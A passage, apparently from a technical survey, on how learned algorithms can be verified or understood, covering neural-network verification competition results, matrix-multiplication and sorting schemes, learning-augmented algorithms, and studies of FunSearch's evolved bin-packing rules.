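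*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 instances in the main part of the competition. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

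| Task of the networks | Parameters | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| Settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 98.6% |
| Database lookups and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 100% |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
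| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Photographs (small vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of the instances for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Success rates also depend on the choice of instances. The transformer benchmark, for example, excludes instances that a simple method could prove.

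Most of the image properties are local. For the transformers, the network must classify one photograph the same way even if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. A proof covers all the altered versions of that photograph but no other photographs. The benchmark for control systems comes closer to certifying a method, because its properties must hold for every state within fixed limits. Its networks are tiny, with only two to six inputs.

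None of the benchmarks concerns a neural solver for routes or packings. The closest is for power grids, where a network predicts the solution of an optimisation problem from electricity demand. The property to prove is that, for every demand close to a given pattern, the predicted settings violate the grid's constraints by no more than a tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved 62 such properties and found counterexamples to six. An operator with such a proof knows in advance that predictions in that range will be nearly feasible, but not whether they will be cheap.

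Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN gave one. When a tool reports that a property fails, the organisers run the network on its counterexample, but when it reports that a property holds, they have no certificate to check and can usually detect an error only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples and warned that the benchmark might not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

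The organisers do include some problems with known answers. One set has 100 SAT formulas turned into networks, and half of the formulas have no solution. Vibecheck, which came second overall, answered all 100 correctly and had no incorrect results in the main competition. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Good results on known cases don't prove that a verifier's other answers are correct. Katz and colleagues hoped in 2017 that verifiers would eventually provide a certificate with each proof, and Ladner and colleagues still describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

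Even a perfect verifier checks only the properties that somebody specifies. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can have flaws that no efficient audit can detect.

### When a finite table covers every input

For a few learned algorithms, a short calculation settles all inputs at once. The best-known examples multiply matrices. The schoolbook method for two 2×2 matrices $A$ and $B$ needs eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

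$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}), & m_2&=(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11},\\
m_3&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}), & m_4&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}),\\
m_5&=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}, & m_6&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12}),\\
m_7&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}).
\end{aligned}$$

The entries of the product $C$ are then

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11}&=m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7, & c_{12}&=m_3+m_5,\\
c_{21}&=m_2+m_4, & c_{22}&=m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6.
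\end{aligned}$$

For the two matrices in the earlier example of Freivalds' test, the seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30, and the formulas give the correct entries 19, 22, 43 and 50.

One correct example proves little, but a proof for all matrices is not much longer. Multiplying out the brackets turns each entry of $C$ into a sum of terms such as $a_{11}b_{22}$. There are 4 × 4 = 16 possible terms and four entries of $C$, which makes 64 coefficients. The definition of matrix multiplication requires eight of them to be 1 and the other 56 to be 0. In $c_{11}$, for example, the term $a_{11}b_{11}$ comes only from $m_1$, so its coefficient is 1. The term $a_{11}b_{22}$ comes from $m_1$ with a plus sign and from $m_5$ with a minus sign, so it cancels. If all 64 coefficients match, the method's formulas are the same as the definition's, so the method is correct for every pair of matrices.

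The general rule has the same form. Let $u_s(i)$ be the coefficient of the $i$-th entry of $A$ in product number $s$, $v_s(j)$ that of the $j$-th entry of $B$, and $w_s(k)$ the factor with which the product enters the $k$-th entry of $C$. A scheme with $r$ products is correct if

$$\sum_{s=1}^{r} u_s(i)\,v_s(j)\,w_s(k) = T_{ijk} \quad\text{for all } i, j, k,$$

where $T$ is the fixed table of zeros and ones. For 4×4 matrices each of the three indices runs from 1 to 16, so the table has 4,096 entries, of which 64 are ones.

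Strassen's scheme also works when the matrix entries are themselves matrices, because it never swaps the order of two factors. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using the scheme twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a system trained by reward, found a scheme with 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For matrices of complex numbers, 49 remained the best count until 2025, when Novikov and colleagues reported that a search program evolved by AlphaEvolve had found a scheme with 48.

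Someone who knows nothing about either can still verify the result. Each of the 4,096 sums has 48 terms, about 200,000 in all, which a laptop can compute almost instantly. Checking this table once covers every product, whereas Freivalds' test has to be repeated for each one. The arithmetic has to be exact, so Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which poses improving this record as an open problem, calls for coefficients in a form that can be checked exactly. A scheme that passes can still magnify rounding errors when a computer runs it with ordinary decimals, and researchers have since looked for more accurate variants.

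People have improved on AlphaEvolve's scheme in other ways. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) removed the need for complex numbers, and a catalogue at the University of Lille lists this version as matching the best known count. The record was still 48 in autumn 2026, when *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the number of additions and other operations around the 48 products to 204.

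Nobody has shown that 47 products are impossible for complex matrices. The table can confirm a scheme that someone has found, but it cannot rule out one with fewer products. For 2×2 matrices, mathematicians proved in 1971 that seven products are necessary. For 3×3 matrices, Julian Laderman published a scheme with 23 products in 1976, and anyone can check its 729 coefficients. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that 22 are not enough, but only for arithmetic modulo 2. The best lower bound that holds for every kind of number is 19.

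### Sorting a handful of numbers

Short sorting routines can also be verified by checking a finite number of cases. In 2023, Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev, a system that learned by trial and error to write such routines in assembly language, the basic instructions of a processor. Its routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the human-written benchmark, and its routine for five has 42 instead of 46.

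During the search, an evaluator ran each candidate on test lists and compared the results with correctly sorted ones. For most programs, passing such tests would only be evidence of correctness, but for these routines it can be proof, because they only compare numbers and move them around. They treat (2, 9, 5) exactly like (10, 30, 20), where the smallest, largest and middle numbers are in the same places. Three numbers can be in only 13 different orders, counting ties, and five numbers in 541. If a routine passes a test that includes every order for a given length, it will correctly sort every list of that length. The number of tests needed grows quickly, and ten numbers have more than 100 million orders.

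The routines were also short enough for people to study. One step computed the smallest of three numbers A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so comparing A with B was enough, which fully explains the saving in that step. The developers translated the routines into C++, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library reviewed and adopted them.

Both kinds of check work because the correct answer is simple to describe. A fixed formula gives the matrix product, and a sorted list is easy to recognise. Nobody has a comparable table for the quality of tours.

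### Guarantees that do not depend on the learned part

If nobody can prove anything useful about a learned component, a designer can put it where its mistakes do not make the answer wrong. Branch and bound, the method behind many exact solvers, has such a place. The solver keeps the best answer found so far and splits the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain road and tours that do not. For each case it computes a lower bound on the cost. If the bound is no better than the best answer so far, the solver discards the case. Otherwise it splits it again.

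A learned rule can choose which road to split on. In 2019 Maxime Gasse and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate strong branching, a hand-designed rule that chooses well but slowly because it tries many splits before picking one. A bad choice by the network does not make the final answer wrong, because every tour either uses the chosen road or does not.

A bad choice of split makes the proof take longer. In the small network example above, splitting at $x = 0$ finished the proof immediately. Splitting at 0.9 would be just as valid, but the rough bound for inputs between −1 and 0.9 would still be 1.9, so the tool would have to split again. With a poor rule, a solver could run for years on a hard instance. The guarantee also assumes that the rest of the solver is correct and that the learned rule only chooses between splits. It therefore doesn't cover the classifier of Lauri and colleagues,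 which discards points before the solver starts.

A simpler design runs a learned and a classical algorithm side by side, checks that both answers are feasible and returns the better one, so the result is never worse than the classical answer. In 1976, Nicos Christofides described a method for finding tours that are never more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour, provided that a direct trip is never longer than a detour. A user who runs it next to a neural solver keeps this guarantee however badly the network does. If the network crashes or takes too long, the classical answer is still available. Running the second algorithm takes extra time.

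### Algorithms with predictions

An algorithm cannot compare two finished answers if it must make irrevocable decisions without knowing the future. For example, a packer who has to load each item as it arrives cannot try two packings and keep the better one. Research on algorithms with predictions deals with such problems. The algorithm uses advice from a learned predictor, and its designer proves two bounds on how much worse its result can be than the best result possible in hindsight. The consistency bound applies when the prediction is good, and the robustness bound applies however bad it is. Thodoris Lykouris and Sergei Vassilvitskii introduced this pair of terms in 2018.

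The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for €10 a day or buy them for €100, but does not know how many days the season will last. Buying at once is best if the season lasts at least ten days, and renting is best if it is shorter. Without any prediction, the skier can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. The skier then spends at most €190 when €100 would have been enough, which is 1.9 times the minimum, and no fixed buying day has a better worst-case ratio.

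Suppose a learned model predicts whether the season will last at least ten days. In 2018, Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar analysed a rule that follows such predictions cautiously. The skier picks a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, with a smaller $\lambda$ meaning more trust in the model. If buying costs as much as $b$ days of rent, the skier buys on day $\lambda b$ when the model predicts a long season and on day $b/\lambda$ when it predicts a short one, rounding up. With $b = 10$ and $\lambda = 1/2$, the skier buys on day 5 or day 20.

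If the model correctly predicts a long season, the skier pays €40 in rent and €100 for the skis, which is 1.4 times the lowest possible cost. If it predicts a long season and the snow melts after day 5, the skier still pays €140, which is 2.8 times the lowest possible cost of €50. The worst case is a long season that the model predicted would be short. The skier then rents for 19 days before buying the skis and pays €290 in total, which is 2.9 times the lowest possible cost.

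| Rule | Worst ratio, prediction right | Worst ratio, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the prediction, buy on day 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Trust it completely | 1 | No limit |
| Follow it cautiously, with λ = 1/2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

In general, the cautious rule costs at most $1+\lambda$ times the minimum if the prediction is right and at most $1+1/\lambda$ times if it is wrong. These bounds hold even if nobody understands the model. But a skier with a bad model can pay 2.9 times the minimum, which is worse than the 1.9 times available without any model. Choosing $\lambda$ sensibly requires testing the model to estimate how often it is right.

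### Models that prove their own answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed in 2024 to train models that prove each answer to a verifier. Such models are a learned counterpart of certifying algorithms. The verifier is a fixed program, designed and analysed by people, that may send the model queries before accepting or rejecting the answer. Whatever the model does, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is small.

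Their experiments used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. Suppose the model receives 30 and 21 and answers 3. The verifier can see that 3 divides both, but it also needs to know that no larger number does. The model therefore supplies two more numbers, −2 and 3, and the verifier confirms that

$$(-2)\times 30 + 3\times 21 = 3.$$

Any number that divides both 30 and 21 also divides the left side, so it divides 3 and cannot be larger than 3.

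The researchers trained small transformers to produce such proofs, either by having them imitate examples of successful exchanges with the verifier or by rewarding them when the verifier accepted. Imitation worked much better when the examples included the intermediate steps of the calculation.

The protection against wrong answers holds for every input, because it depends only on the verifier. The guarantee that the model will give a correct answer and prove it is weaker, because it is statistical and covers only inputs like those in training. After a distribution shift, the verifier may reject the model's proofs much more often, and the user will then need a fallback, but wrong answers will still rarely get through. The approach also needs a problem whose answers have proofs that the model can produce and the verifier can check with limited computation. A model that plans tours could learn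 to supply a lower bound on tour length with each tour, though a short proof of optimality may not exist for every map.

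## Evolved programs that can be read but not easily explained

Evolved programs are source code, so a person who reads one might be able to work out why it performs well and where it will fail. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, is a good test of this. Its developers published the programs it evolved and said that such programs tend to be interpretable, and two other groups have since examined the ones for bin packing.

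### What the developers of FunSearch claimed

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) presented FunSearch. Like AlphaEvolve, FunSearch repeatedly prompts a language model for programs, scores them and stores them, but it evolves only one function. The user writes the rest of the program, including the code that builds a solution step by step. In each prompt, the model gets two earlier versions of the function, with the better one last, and writes a third. High-scoring versions are more likely to appear in later prompts, as are shorter ones among versions with the same score. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the language model.

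FunSearch's developers wrote that its programs "tend to be interpretable", by which they meant "clearly easier to read and understand compared to a list of numbers". That comparison suits the mathematical problems in the paper. For one of them, FunSearch found a few lines of code that generate a set of 237,984 vectors, and the code is much easier to study than the vectors. In bin packing, however, the alternative to an evolved program is a hand-designed rule that fits into one sentence. A packing program can therefore be easier to understand than a list of numbers without being interpretable in the stricter sense that people can predict what it will do and explain why it performs well.

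The published code is also slightly tidier than what the search produced. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), the developers removed unused lines, renamed some variables and added comments.

### A packing rule worked by hand

FunSearch worked on online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the packer must place each one before seeing the next. The usual hand-designed rules are First Fit, which picks the first bin with enough room, and Best Fit, which picks the fullest bin with enough room. FunSearch evolved a function that scores every bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. Empty bins are always among the candidates.

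Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, a paper they revised in June 2026, analysed the two best rules. They call them c12 and c14, after the figures that show the code in FunSearch's supplement. The rule c12 is for bins with a capacity of 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. It looks only at how much space would be left in a bin after packing the item:

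| Space left after packing | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of 60 arrives and three bins have 75, 90 and 150 units of space, and the last is empty. Best Fit puts the item into the bin with 75. The item would leave 15, 30 or 90 units of space in the respective bins, and c12 gives these leftovers scores of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99. The tie goes to the earlier bin, so c12 puts the item into the bin with 90.

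Best Fit has left a gap of 15, which is useless because no item is smaller than 20. With c12, the gap is 30, and a small item may still fill it. If the next two items are 70 and 28, c12 puts the 70 into the bin with 75 free and the 28 into the gap of 30. Best Fit puts the 70 into the bin with 90 free, which leaves gaps of 15 and 20, so it has to open the empty bin for the 28.

The principle is to fit an item tightly or else leave room for another. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had themselves noted that several of the evolved rules use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and that this avoids small gaps that nothing is likely to fill.

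The code is more complicated than the principle. No item is larger than 100, so an empty bin always has at least 50 units left after packing and scores 0.99. c12 therefore never uses a bin that scores between 0.9 and 0.98, and the different scores in that range all have the same effect. Herrmann and Pallez point out that removing ten lines of the function would not change any packing. A gap of 12 scores higher than a gap of 9 for no reason, which could mislead someone who took the numbers at face value.

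### Where the principle stops working

In tests by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, the evolved rules used fewer bins than both hand-designed rules on every set of lists. The table gives the percentage by which each rule's bin count exceeded a lower bound on the number needed if all items were known in advance. The evolved rule is c12 for the uniform sizes and c14 for the Weibull sizes, which follow a bell-like curve with few very small items.

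| Item sizes | Items per list | First Fit | Best Fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Uniform | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Uniform | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

FunSearch evolved c12 on lists of 120 items. Its lead grew on longer lists, which the developers took as a sign that it generalises, but they did not report results for shorter lists. Herrmann and Pallez tested shorter lists and found that c12 did worse on average than Best Fit on those with fewer than 90 items.

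The principle explains why, so someone who understood c12 could have predicted this result without any test. Leaving room for another item helps only if a suitable one arrives. Suppose that after the item of 60 in the example above, the only remaining item is an 85. Best Fit still has the bin with 90 units left, so it uses two bins. With c12, the open bins have 75 and 30 units left, so the 85 needs a third bin. On a long list, a suitable item usually arrives, but when a short list ends, many bins still have room for a second or third item.

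### A rule of three lines that took experiments to understand

The rule c14, for bins with a capacity of 100, has only three lines before it returns its scores. The first computes

$$f(s,b)=\frac{(c-b)^2}{s}+\left(\frac{b}{s}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{1}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the size of the item, $b$ is the space in the bin and $c$ is the largest space in any bin, which is 100 as long as one is empty. The second line changes the sign of the score for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. The last line is

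`score[1:] -= score[:-1]`

It subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list.

Without the last line, the rule would be easy to describe. It would put each item in a bin that the item fills exactly, if there is one, and otherwise open a new bin. This would pack poorly, since a bin would receive a second item only if that item filled it completely. So the good performance depends on the last line, which makes each bin's score depend on its neighbour.

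For example, suppose an item of size 40 arrives and the bins have 45, 70 and 100 units of space. The table shows what happens if the first two bins swap places in the list.

| Space in the bins, in list order | Scores before the last line | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 70, 100 | −76.9, −25.6, −6.4 | −76.9, 51.3, 19.2 | The bin with 70 |
| 70, 45, 100 | −25.6, −76.9, −6.4 | −25.6, −51.3, 70.5 | The empty bin |

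The item and the spaces are the same in both rows, but c14 opens a new bin in the second. The order of the bins doesn't matter in the packing problem.

Herrmann and Pallez write that they could get no further than this line by reading the code, so they turned to experiments. They had noticed that c14 tends to favour nearly empty bins, so they compared it with Worst Fit, a hand-designed rule that puts each item into the emptiest bin already in use. They ran both rules on 50,000 items and recorded every choice. When neither rule opened a new bin, both usually chose the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when Worst Fit did not. In those cases, Worst Fit mostly left less than about 20 units of space in the bin it chose.

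In their summary, c14 puts the item in a bin that it fills exactly, if there is one. Otherwise, if some bin would have more than about 20 units left, c14 uses the emptiest one. If no bin would, it opens a new bin. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. The summary is approximate, and the second row of the table is an exception, because the bin with 70 would have had 30 units left.

Herrmann and Pallez, who work on scheduling, needed several rounds of experiments to study c14, and they report only the successful ones. They conclude that they studied c14 as they would a black box, and that having the source code did not make it interpretable.

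### A rule that came with its own description

Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which Fei Liu and colleagues published in 2024, seems designed to avoid this problem. Its language model writes a short description of each idea in plain language together with the code, and the search evolves both. Liu and colleagues used the same five training lists as for c14. Apart from a constant that makes no difference, the best rule gives a bin the score

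$$\frac{b}{(e^{b-s}+0.7)\,e^{b-s}}+\frac{s}{b}\sqrt{b-s}+(0.5 \text{ if } b>4s).$$

This function depends only on the item and the bin, and Herrmann and Pallez found it less opaque than c14, though still hard to explain. The comments in the code do not always help. One describes the last term as a penalty for large bins, but the term adds half a point to the score of bins with a lot of space, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score.

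With bins of 100 and an item of 40, the formula scores a perfect fit at 23.5, a bin with one unit to spare at 5.4, and an empty bin at 3.10. A used bin that would have 2 to 26 units left scores less than the empty bin, and one that would have 27 or more left scores slightly more. The rule therefore fits the item tightly, leaves at least 27 units, or opens a new bin. For an item of 30, the limit is 13 units instead of 27. This is the same principle as in c12, but neither limit is written in the code, and the plain-language part of the search did not reveal it.

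### A simpler rule that packs better

Once they had the principle, Herrmann and Pallez wrote it down as a rule with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

1. If some bin would have at most $a$ units left, use the one that fits best.
2. Otherwise, consider only the bins that would have at least about $b$ units left, and choose among them with a standard rule such as First Fit or Worst Fit.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

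| Item sizes | Capacity | Best settings | Bins saved compared with the evolved rules | Bins saved compared with Best Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20 to 100 | 150 | a = 5, b = 24, First Fit | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull | 100 | a = 1, b = 21, Worst Fit | 0.12% (c14), 0.15% (EoH) | 3.39% |

The savings over the evolved rules are small, but finding the new rule takes much less computing. All the researchers' experiments, including the tuning of $a$ and $b$, run in a few minutes on a laptop. The developers of FunSearch estimated that one of their mathematical searches, with two million samples, would cost $800 to $1,400 in cloud computing.

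People can also predict when the new rule will do badly. Like c12, it wastes bins on short lists. It also wastes space if all the items are small. With $a = 5$ and $b = 24$, a stream of items of size 10 fills each bin only to 120 out of 150, because a thirteenth item would leave 20 units, which is neither a tight fit nor enough room. With fixed settings, the rule is as specialised as c12. However, anyone who knows the new item sizes can choose new settings, and the retuned rule beat all the evolved rules on every other distribution the researchers tried.

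Herrmann and Pallez admit that it may have helped them to know from FunSearch that a rule better than Best Fit existed. But they found no earlier research on packing items with these size distributions, so Best Fit may have been the standard there only because nobody had tried to beat it. FunSearch's results therefore do not show that people would have found the problem hard.

### Ten rules on 6,064 lists

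Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested how well the evolved rules work on other kinds of lists. They ran five evolved rules, including c12, c14 and the one from EoH, and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. For each rule, they calculated the average percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a simple lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin.

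Best Fit came first overall, averaging 5.85 per cent more bins than the lower bound. The rule c12 came second and was close to Best Fit on most datasets, although it was not the sole winner on any. The rule c14, which Sim and colleagues call FSW, averaged 113.21 per cent more bins, which is over twice the lower bound. By this measure it was the worst of the ten rules on every dataset. It matched or beat all the others on only one of the 6,064 instances.

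One of the 12 datasets had Weibull item sizes and a bin capacity of 100, like the lists on which FunSearch evolved c14, but with different distribution parameters. c14 came last even on this dataset. Sim and colleagues confirmed that c14 is excellent on lists of 5,000 items from the distribution it was evolved on, with 0.69 per cent excess bins compared with 4.14 per cent for Best Fit.

The researchers also tested whether better constants would help by running a standard tuning program on four of the evolved rules, with five training lists for each. Across the whole benchmark, the averages improved by less than 1 per cent or got slightly worse. The tuned version of c12 lost most of its advantage on the kind of list it was evolved for. On lists of 1,000 items, its excess rose from 2.47 to 5.16 per cent, which is worse than Best Fit's 4.94. Sim and colleagues suggest that these rules are so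 specialised that tuning cannot make them work on other kinds of list.

### Why an unexplained specialist is a hazard

A specialised rule is fine if its users know what it is specialised for. c12's success depends on the size of the smallest item and the usual number of items, both of which warehouse staff can look up. If the warehouse starts to sell items of size 10, a gap of 15 is no longer useless, and anyone who knows why the rule worked can see that it needs changing.

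A warehouse that chose c14 because of its test results would know only that the rule had worked on one distribution of item sizes. It could not tell from the formula how much the sizes could change before the rule stopped working well. A feasibility check would not detect the problem either, because the packings would still be valid.

The warehouse could detect the waste by comparing the number of bins it used with the lower bound that Sim and colleagues used, or with the result of simulating Best Fit on the same items. In online packing, these comparisons reveal the waste only after it has happened, so the warehouse could switch to Best Fit only for the next batch.

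### When reading the code paid off

Reading evolved code has sometimes worked well. Herrmann and Pallez found c12 relatively easy to interpret, and a principle they recognised in it led to a better rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had a more striking success with the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from an $n$-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, so that no three lie on a line. Mathematicians want to know how fast this maximum grows as $n$ increases.

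One can prove lower bounds on this growth rate by constructing an "admissible set", a collection of vectors that describes how to combine small solutions into large ones. FunSearch found a program that builds such a set from vectors with 12 entries, which raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program. It loops over positions 0 to 11 but, except when looking up entries, uses only each position's remainder after division by 4. It therefore treats the positions within each of four groups alike: 0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; 2, 6 and 10; and 3, 7 and 11.

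This suggested that rotating the entries within a group would leave the set unchanged, and a check confirmed it. Fewer than 1 per cent of full-size sets of this kind have the symmetry. The researchers then had FunSearch look only for symmetric sets, which are far fewer, so it could handle longer vectors. This raised the lower bound to 2.2202, still well below the best known upper bound of 2.756.

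The researchers also used FunSearch to make the program clearer. The original program gave high scores to many vectors that the construction had to skip because they broke the rules. The researchers added a small penalty for each such vector and continued the search. The new program had nine conditions instead of four, but the researchers found its pattern easier to see. A shorter program is therefore not always easier to understand, as c14 also shows.

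The pattern in the admissible-set program was visible in how the code handles positions, but the behaviour of c14 comes from applying its formula thousands of times to a changing list of bins, and a reader cannot see the result from three lines of code. Misreading the admissible-set program would only have wasted some of the mathematicians' time, because a computer can check the finished set completely. Someone who misreads a packing rule, however, may use it on the wrong items.

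Evolved code is also easier to understand if it resembles something people already know. Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch, in *On the use of ML and LLM for hard scheduling problems*, describe experiments at Airbus with a version of bin packing in which certain items may not share a bin. Their evolved program ran in under a hundredth of a second and used on average 0.3 more bins than the best method, while a simple greedy rule used 8.7 more. After reading the code, they concluded it was a slightly more advanced heuristic, close to the best ones already known for the problem.

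In *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models*, Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose a problem with a known answer. The Kalman filter estimates quantities such as an object's position and speed from noisy measurements, and it is provably optimal under certain assumptions. For the half of the filter that predicts the next state, a search that combined basic matrix operations matched the error of the textbook method, and a search driven by a language model came within 0.05 per cent of that error. For the complete filter, the language-model search produced about twice the textbook error. Because the optimum is known, researchers can measure how far an evolved program falls short of it, which they cannot do for most packing or routing problems.

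### Why evolved code contains lines without a purpose

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, found that readers cannot safely assume each line of an evolved program is there for a reason, as they usually can when trying to understand a program written by a person. The researchers recorded 121 runs of four evolution systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks, and kept every intermediate program.

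In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the added lines of code were exact copies of lines that the search had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common kind of edit changed numerical constants. The researchers took 15 programs from the middle of runs and had a standard optimiser adjust only their constants, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 cases, this matched or beat the best program of the whole run. On these tasks, much of the later evolution did little more than tune numbers. This fits the bin packing result, where a simple rule with two tuned numbers replaced both c12 and c14.

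The details of a successful program are also partly accidental. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 steps at which a run had reached a new best score and, for each step, gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about three quarters of the original score. A reader who tries to explain every line of the original may be explaining details that would have been different if the model had been prompted again.

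### Making evolved programs simpler

Some newer systems try to clean up the code during the search. *Rethinking LLM-Driven Heuristic Design* (2026) warns that evolved heuristics accumulate brittle logic that fits only particular instances. It adds a step in which a language model merges duplicate branches and removes dead or redundant code. The system keeps the rewritten program only if its performance stays within a small margin of the original's. This step could remove the pointless scores from c12, but it would help less with c14, whose strangest line is neither dead nor redundant.

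Another approach is to choose a simpler program at the end of the search. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play a repeated game. The researchers measured simplicity by Halstead effort, a formula based on how many different operators and variables a program has and how often they occur. They studied the simplest programs that still fitted the data well instead of those that fitted best. They treat the mechanisms in these programs as hypotheses about the players that still need testing. Halstead effort measures how complicated a program's text is, so a low score doesn't show that anyone could predict the program's behaviour on new inputs.

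Restricting what the search may change seems to help more. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) improved a program that checks hardware designs by proving that a circuit can never reach a forbidden state. The language model could edit only small, marked parts of the code, which control where the program spends its effort. The accepted edits form a sequence that a human engineer might have written. The first edits measure whether a kind of work is making progress, later ones skip work that repeatedly achieves little, and the last ones divide the effort according to the results. The paper describes the resulting rules as simple, readable and easy to audit. The code that constructs the proofs stayed the same, so a bad rule, like a bad choice of splits in branch and bound, would only waste time. This approach may not carry over to programs that a search rewrites entirely, such as some evolved SAT solvers.

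### Explanations written by language models

Engineers who cannot understand an evolved program can ask a language model to explain it. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and researchers with experience in algorithm design while they explored a run of 50 evolved programs. The participants consistently said that they could not tell from the code and scores what strategy a program was using. A ninth expert, one of the paper's co-authors, routinely pasted the code into ChatGPT to ask for the idea behind it.

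The researchers then built a tool with summaries, comparisons and a chat window that explains code line by line. Twelve people tried it and an existing tool, and rated how well each helped them understand the programs and the search. The new tool averaged 6.20 out of 7 and the existing one 4.65, and the chat explanations were the highest-rated feature. These ratings record how well people felt they understood, and the study did not measure whether they could predict what a program would do. Liang and colleagues warn that the generated explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field.

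*EvoSpeak* (2025) also uses a language model to turn evolved scheduling formulas into plain language, and suggests that this will help people trust and adopt them in safety-critical settings such as healthcare scheduling. That trust would be misplaced if the explanation were wrong. In the Airbus experiments, a language model summarised how the programs for a difficult scheduling problem had evolved, and described the result as a sophisticated combination of known search methods that had learned to avoid deadlocks. But Povéda and Teichteil-Koenigsbuch report that these programs found valid schedules for just over half of the small instances used in the search and for none of the larger ones.

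*Ballad* (November 2026), a paper about choosing between language models during such searches, reprints the code of c14 under the name `priority_v0` and describes it as a "handcrafted polynomial" followed by a "neighbour-difference smoothing pass". But FunSearch evolved the formula, and subtracting neighbouring scores does not smooth them. Smoothing makes neighbouring values more alike. When the bins changed places in the example with the item of 40, the last line of c14 widened the range of scores from between −77 and −6 to between −51 and 71. Nobody could use the description to predict which bin c14 will choose.

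## Experiments inside neural networks that plan routes

A neural solver's method is stored in its weights rather than in readable source code. Researchers can run the solver on any map, record its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes, and change some of them to see what happens. Since 2025, several groups have studied the activations of networks that solve the travelling salesman problem, hoping to learn what rule the training produced and where it will fail.

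### How AM, POMO and LEHD build a tour

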